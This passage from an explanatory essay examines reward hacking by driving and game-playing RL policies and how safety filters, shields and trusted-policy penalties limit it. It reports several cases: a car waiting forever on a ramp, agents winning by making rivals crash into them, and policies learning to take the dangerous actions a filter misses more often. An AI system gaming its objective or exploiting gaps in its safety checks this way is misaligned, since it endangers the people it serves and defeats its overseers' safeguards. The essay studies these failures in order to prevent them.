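- The shield leaves a real choice in at least one state. If it permits a single action everywhere, only one policy remains.

Calling an objective "hackable" is also a weak claim. Skalse and colleagues stress that it does not mean hacking will happen, since training may never find the conflicting policies. The definition also does not measure the damage, which could be one second of delay. They suggest a version that counts a conflict only if the true returns differ by more than some amount.

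A defender of filters can use that version. With a filter, the objectives still conflict, but the largest losses are gone because the car can no longer crash. The argument then depends on the claim that the remaining losses are minor.

### What comfort and time can cost

Delay has no upper limit. A car that waits on the ramp forever, as in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, only delays its passengers, but one of them may be on the way to hospital. During the San Francisco power cut, stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Under a specification that covers only collisions, that delay is harmless.

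The permitted actions can also include making others crash. In the Snake experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield stopped the agent's snake from running its head into either snake's body or the rival's head, but it had no rule against the rival running into the agent's body. When the reward encouraged cutting the rival off, all three agents trained with a shield won by making the rival crash into them instead of concentrating on collecting apples.

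That was a legitimate way to win the game, so the reward was not wrong. But a driving objective could reward the same behaviour by accident, for example by giving points for keeping other cars from getting ahead. RSS would not always prevent the resulting crash, since it makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance.

Removing an action can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. Its objective rewards speed, deducts a little for any contact and gives no weight to the cyclist's fear. Without a filter, the car crosses the line and passes with plenty of room, because the lower risk of contact makes this score slightly higher than a tight pass. If a filter forbids crossing the line, the highest-scoring option left is to pass within the lane, 40 centimetres from the cyclist. RSS would allow this, because with the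 sideways limits from the earlier example it requires only 16 centimetres between two road users who are travelling straight ahead. Waiting would be better for everyone, but it scores lowest. The example is invented, but the problem is general, because a policy whose first choice is removed still uses the wrong objective to choose among the remaining actions.

### Training against a filter's mistakes

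A perfect filter would block every dangerous action, but real filters sometimes let one through because they depend on sensors and, in some cases, on learned estimates of safety. If these errors were unrelated to reward, their frequency in tests would be a fair guide to their frequency on the road. But training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so if the dangerous actions that a filter misses earn more reward, the policy can learn to take them more often than it did in tests.

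Suppose a filter wrongly permits a dangerous but time-saving merge in one of every 1,000 traffic scenes. A policy that merges without waiting for particular scenes encounters the error in 0.1% of its merges. A policy that has learned to slow down until such a scene appears might encounter it in 20% of its merges, which would be 200 times the error rate measured in tests.

The evidence that policies do this is thin and comes from outside road driving. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli warn that if a shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the policy can get stuck proposing them because they earned high rewards. They mention that this was observed earlier in robotics. Their remedy assigns every action the shield rejects a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative, so the policy stops favoring those actions. This works once the shield has learned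 to reject an unsafe action, but any unsafe action it still lets through keeps its reward.

A policy can keep choosing actions that a filter must override, even if the filter makes no mistakes. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, describe a simulated robot whose most rewarding route runs through an unsafe area. The task policy steers towards the area, the shield brakes, and the task policy steers towards it again. They suspect that this conflict explains why the returns varied so much in their tests. Penalties that gave the task policy some information about safety made training more stable. In a car, the same conflict would keep the vehicle close to the safety limit, where a small measurement error does the most harm.

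Whether a policy comes to depend on its filter seems to vary with the task. The Snake agents trained with a shield collided more often once it was removed than agents trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues saw the same pattern in a more cautious agent when they paused training every 10,000 steps to run 1,000 games without the shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports the opposite result for tasks with rare rewards. Agents that lost their shield after 1,000 episodes still did better than agents that had never had one. When the shield was phased out gradually, some violations returned, but considerably fewer than without a shield. One likely reason for the difference is that the shield had helped these agents find the rare reward, whereas it had kept the Snake agents from learning from collisions.

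Keeping the filter on during both training and use gives the best results. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that training with the filter improved final performance and reduced chattering, which is rapid switching between the policy and the filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to race past each other to a touchdown line, with the same filter in training and in use. In simulation, their policies had the highest win rate against eight other safe-learning methods and were the hardest for an opponent to exploit. A real robot also coped with a human opponent.

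These results are encouraging for a filter that works well and stays on, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when the objective is wrong. In the touchdown game, a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so its policy had little to gain from a gap in the filter. A fair test would combine an imperfect filter with a reward for the behaviour the filter is supposed to stop.

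### Staying close to a trusted driver

Designers can also limit a policy by penalising it for behaving unlike one they already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) observes that a proxy usually looks sensible under ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The correlation breaks down when training leads the policy into situations that human drivers rarely create, such as a car parked permanently on a ramp.

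They therefore define reward hacking as getting a lower true return than the trusted policy. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense requires much less than avoiding it under the definition used by Skalse and colleagues, because the proxy and the true objective may conflict as long as the trained policy is no worse than the trusted one.

Their method compares how the two policies spend their time. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that the trained policy spends taking action a in state s, with later moments counting for less, and let μ₀(s, a) be the trusted policy's share. The chi-squared divergence measures the difference:

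χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. The bound holds if the trained policy does only things that the trusted policy sometimes does.

Suppose human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on a ramp, a trained policy spends 10%, and everything else keeps its usual proportions, so χ² is 9.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the policy must improve the proxy by about 1.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. A policy that stops on the ramp 0.2% of the time needs an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations.

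Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the traffic simulation from the ramp experiment, with average speed as the proxy and total commuting time as the basis of the true objective. The trusted policy imitated human driving. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Policy | True return, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for choosing different actions | −1.29 |
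| Average speed, with a penalty for spending time differently | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

Training on average speed alone gave a result 25 times worse than the trusted policy's. With the penalty for spending time differently from the trusted policy, training on the same proxy achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true objective. These figures are medians over five runs, with each penalty set to the strength that gave the best true return. A carmaker that cannot measure the true objective would have to choose the strength some other way, and the theorem's recommended value depends on a correlation the carmaker could only estimate.

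A collision filter would permit the endless wait on the ramp. The penalty discourages it, even without a rule about ramps, because people rarely wait there for long. But the penalty can only discourage a crash, whereas a filter forbids it. Human drivers sometimes crash, so a policy that imitates them starts with some tendency to crash. The penalty also discourages rare behaviour when it is right, such as edging over a stop line to let an ambulance through.

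The two methods could be combined, with a filter to prevent collisions and a penalty to discourage strange behaviour among the actions the filter permits. The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a filter, so they did not test this combination.

### Whether a specification is easier to write than an objective

Alshiekh and colleagues built shielding on the idea that designers may know the safety rules without knowing how to measure good driving. A safety rule needs no exchange rate between injuries and minutes, which is where most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined went wrong. It can also be very short. The 2024 paper by Goodall and Belardinelli gives this example for a simple self-driving car:

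¬collision ∧ (red_light → stop)

Skalse and colleagues likewise list constrained learning among the possible alternatives to relying on a reward alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues disagree, arguing that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. A strict filter has no weights, but it has numbers that set similar trade-offs. For example, a car that counts on 4 m/s² of its own braking instead of 6 keeps a longer gap, which gives it a larger safety margin but leaves less road for everyone else.

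The terms in a short formula also need definitions. If a shield's software recognised a red light by the coloured line in the Tartu simulator, the car could still drive round the end of the line without breaking the formula above. The designers would have made the same mistake in the specification instead of the reward.

The optimistic view is right about a short list of physical events, because a rule like "Do not hit anything" is easier to state than good driving and engineers can prove things about it. But the argument for filters needs a list of every serious harm, including causing a pile-up among other vehicles and delaying an ambulance. Writing that list takes much the same judgement about what matters as writing the objective.

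A longer list of rules also makes it harder to meet the assumption that a harmless action always remains. The rule against crossing a solid line protects oncoming traffic, but it also traps the car behind a broken-down lorry. If another rule required a generous distance from cyclists, the car could not squeeze past one within the lane, and on a narrow road it would have to follow at cycling speed until the solid line ended. Each new rule covers a harm that the old list missed but leaves the car with fewer possible responses when something unexpected happens.
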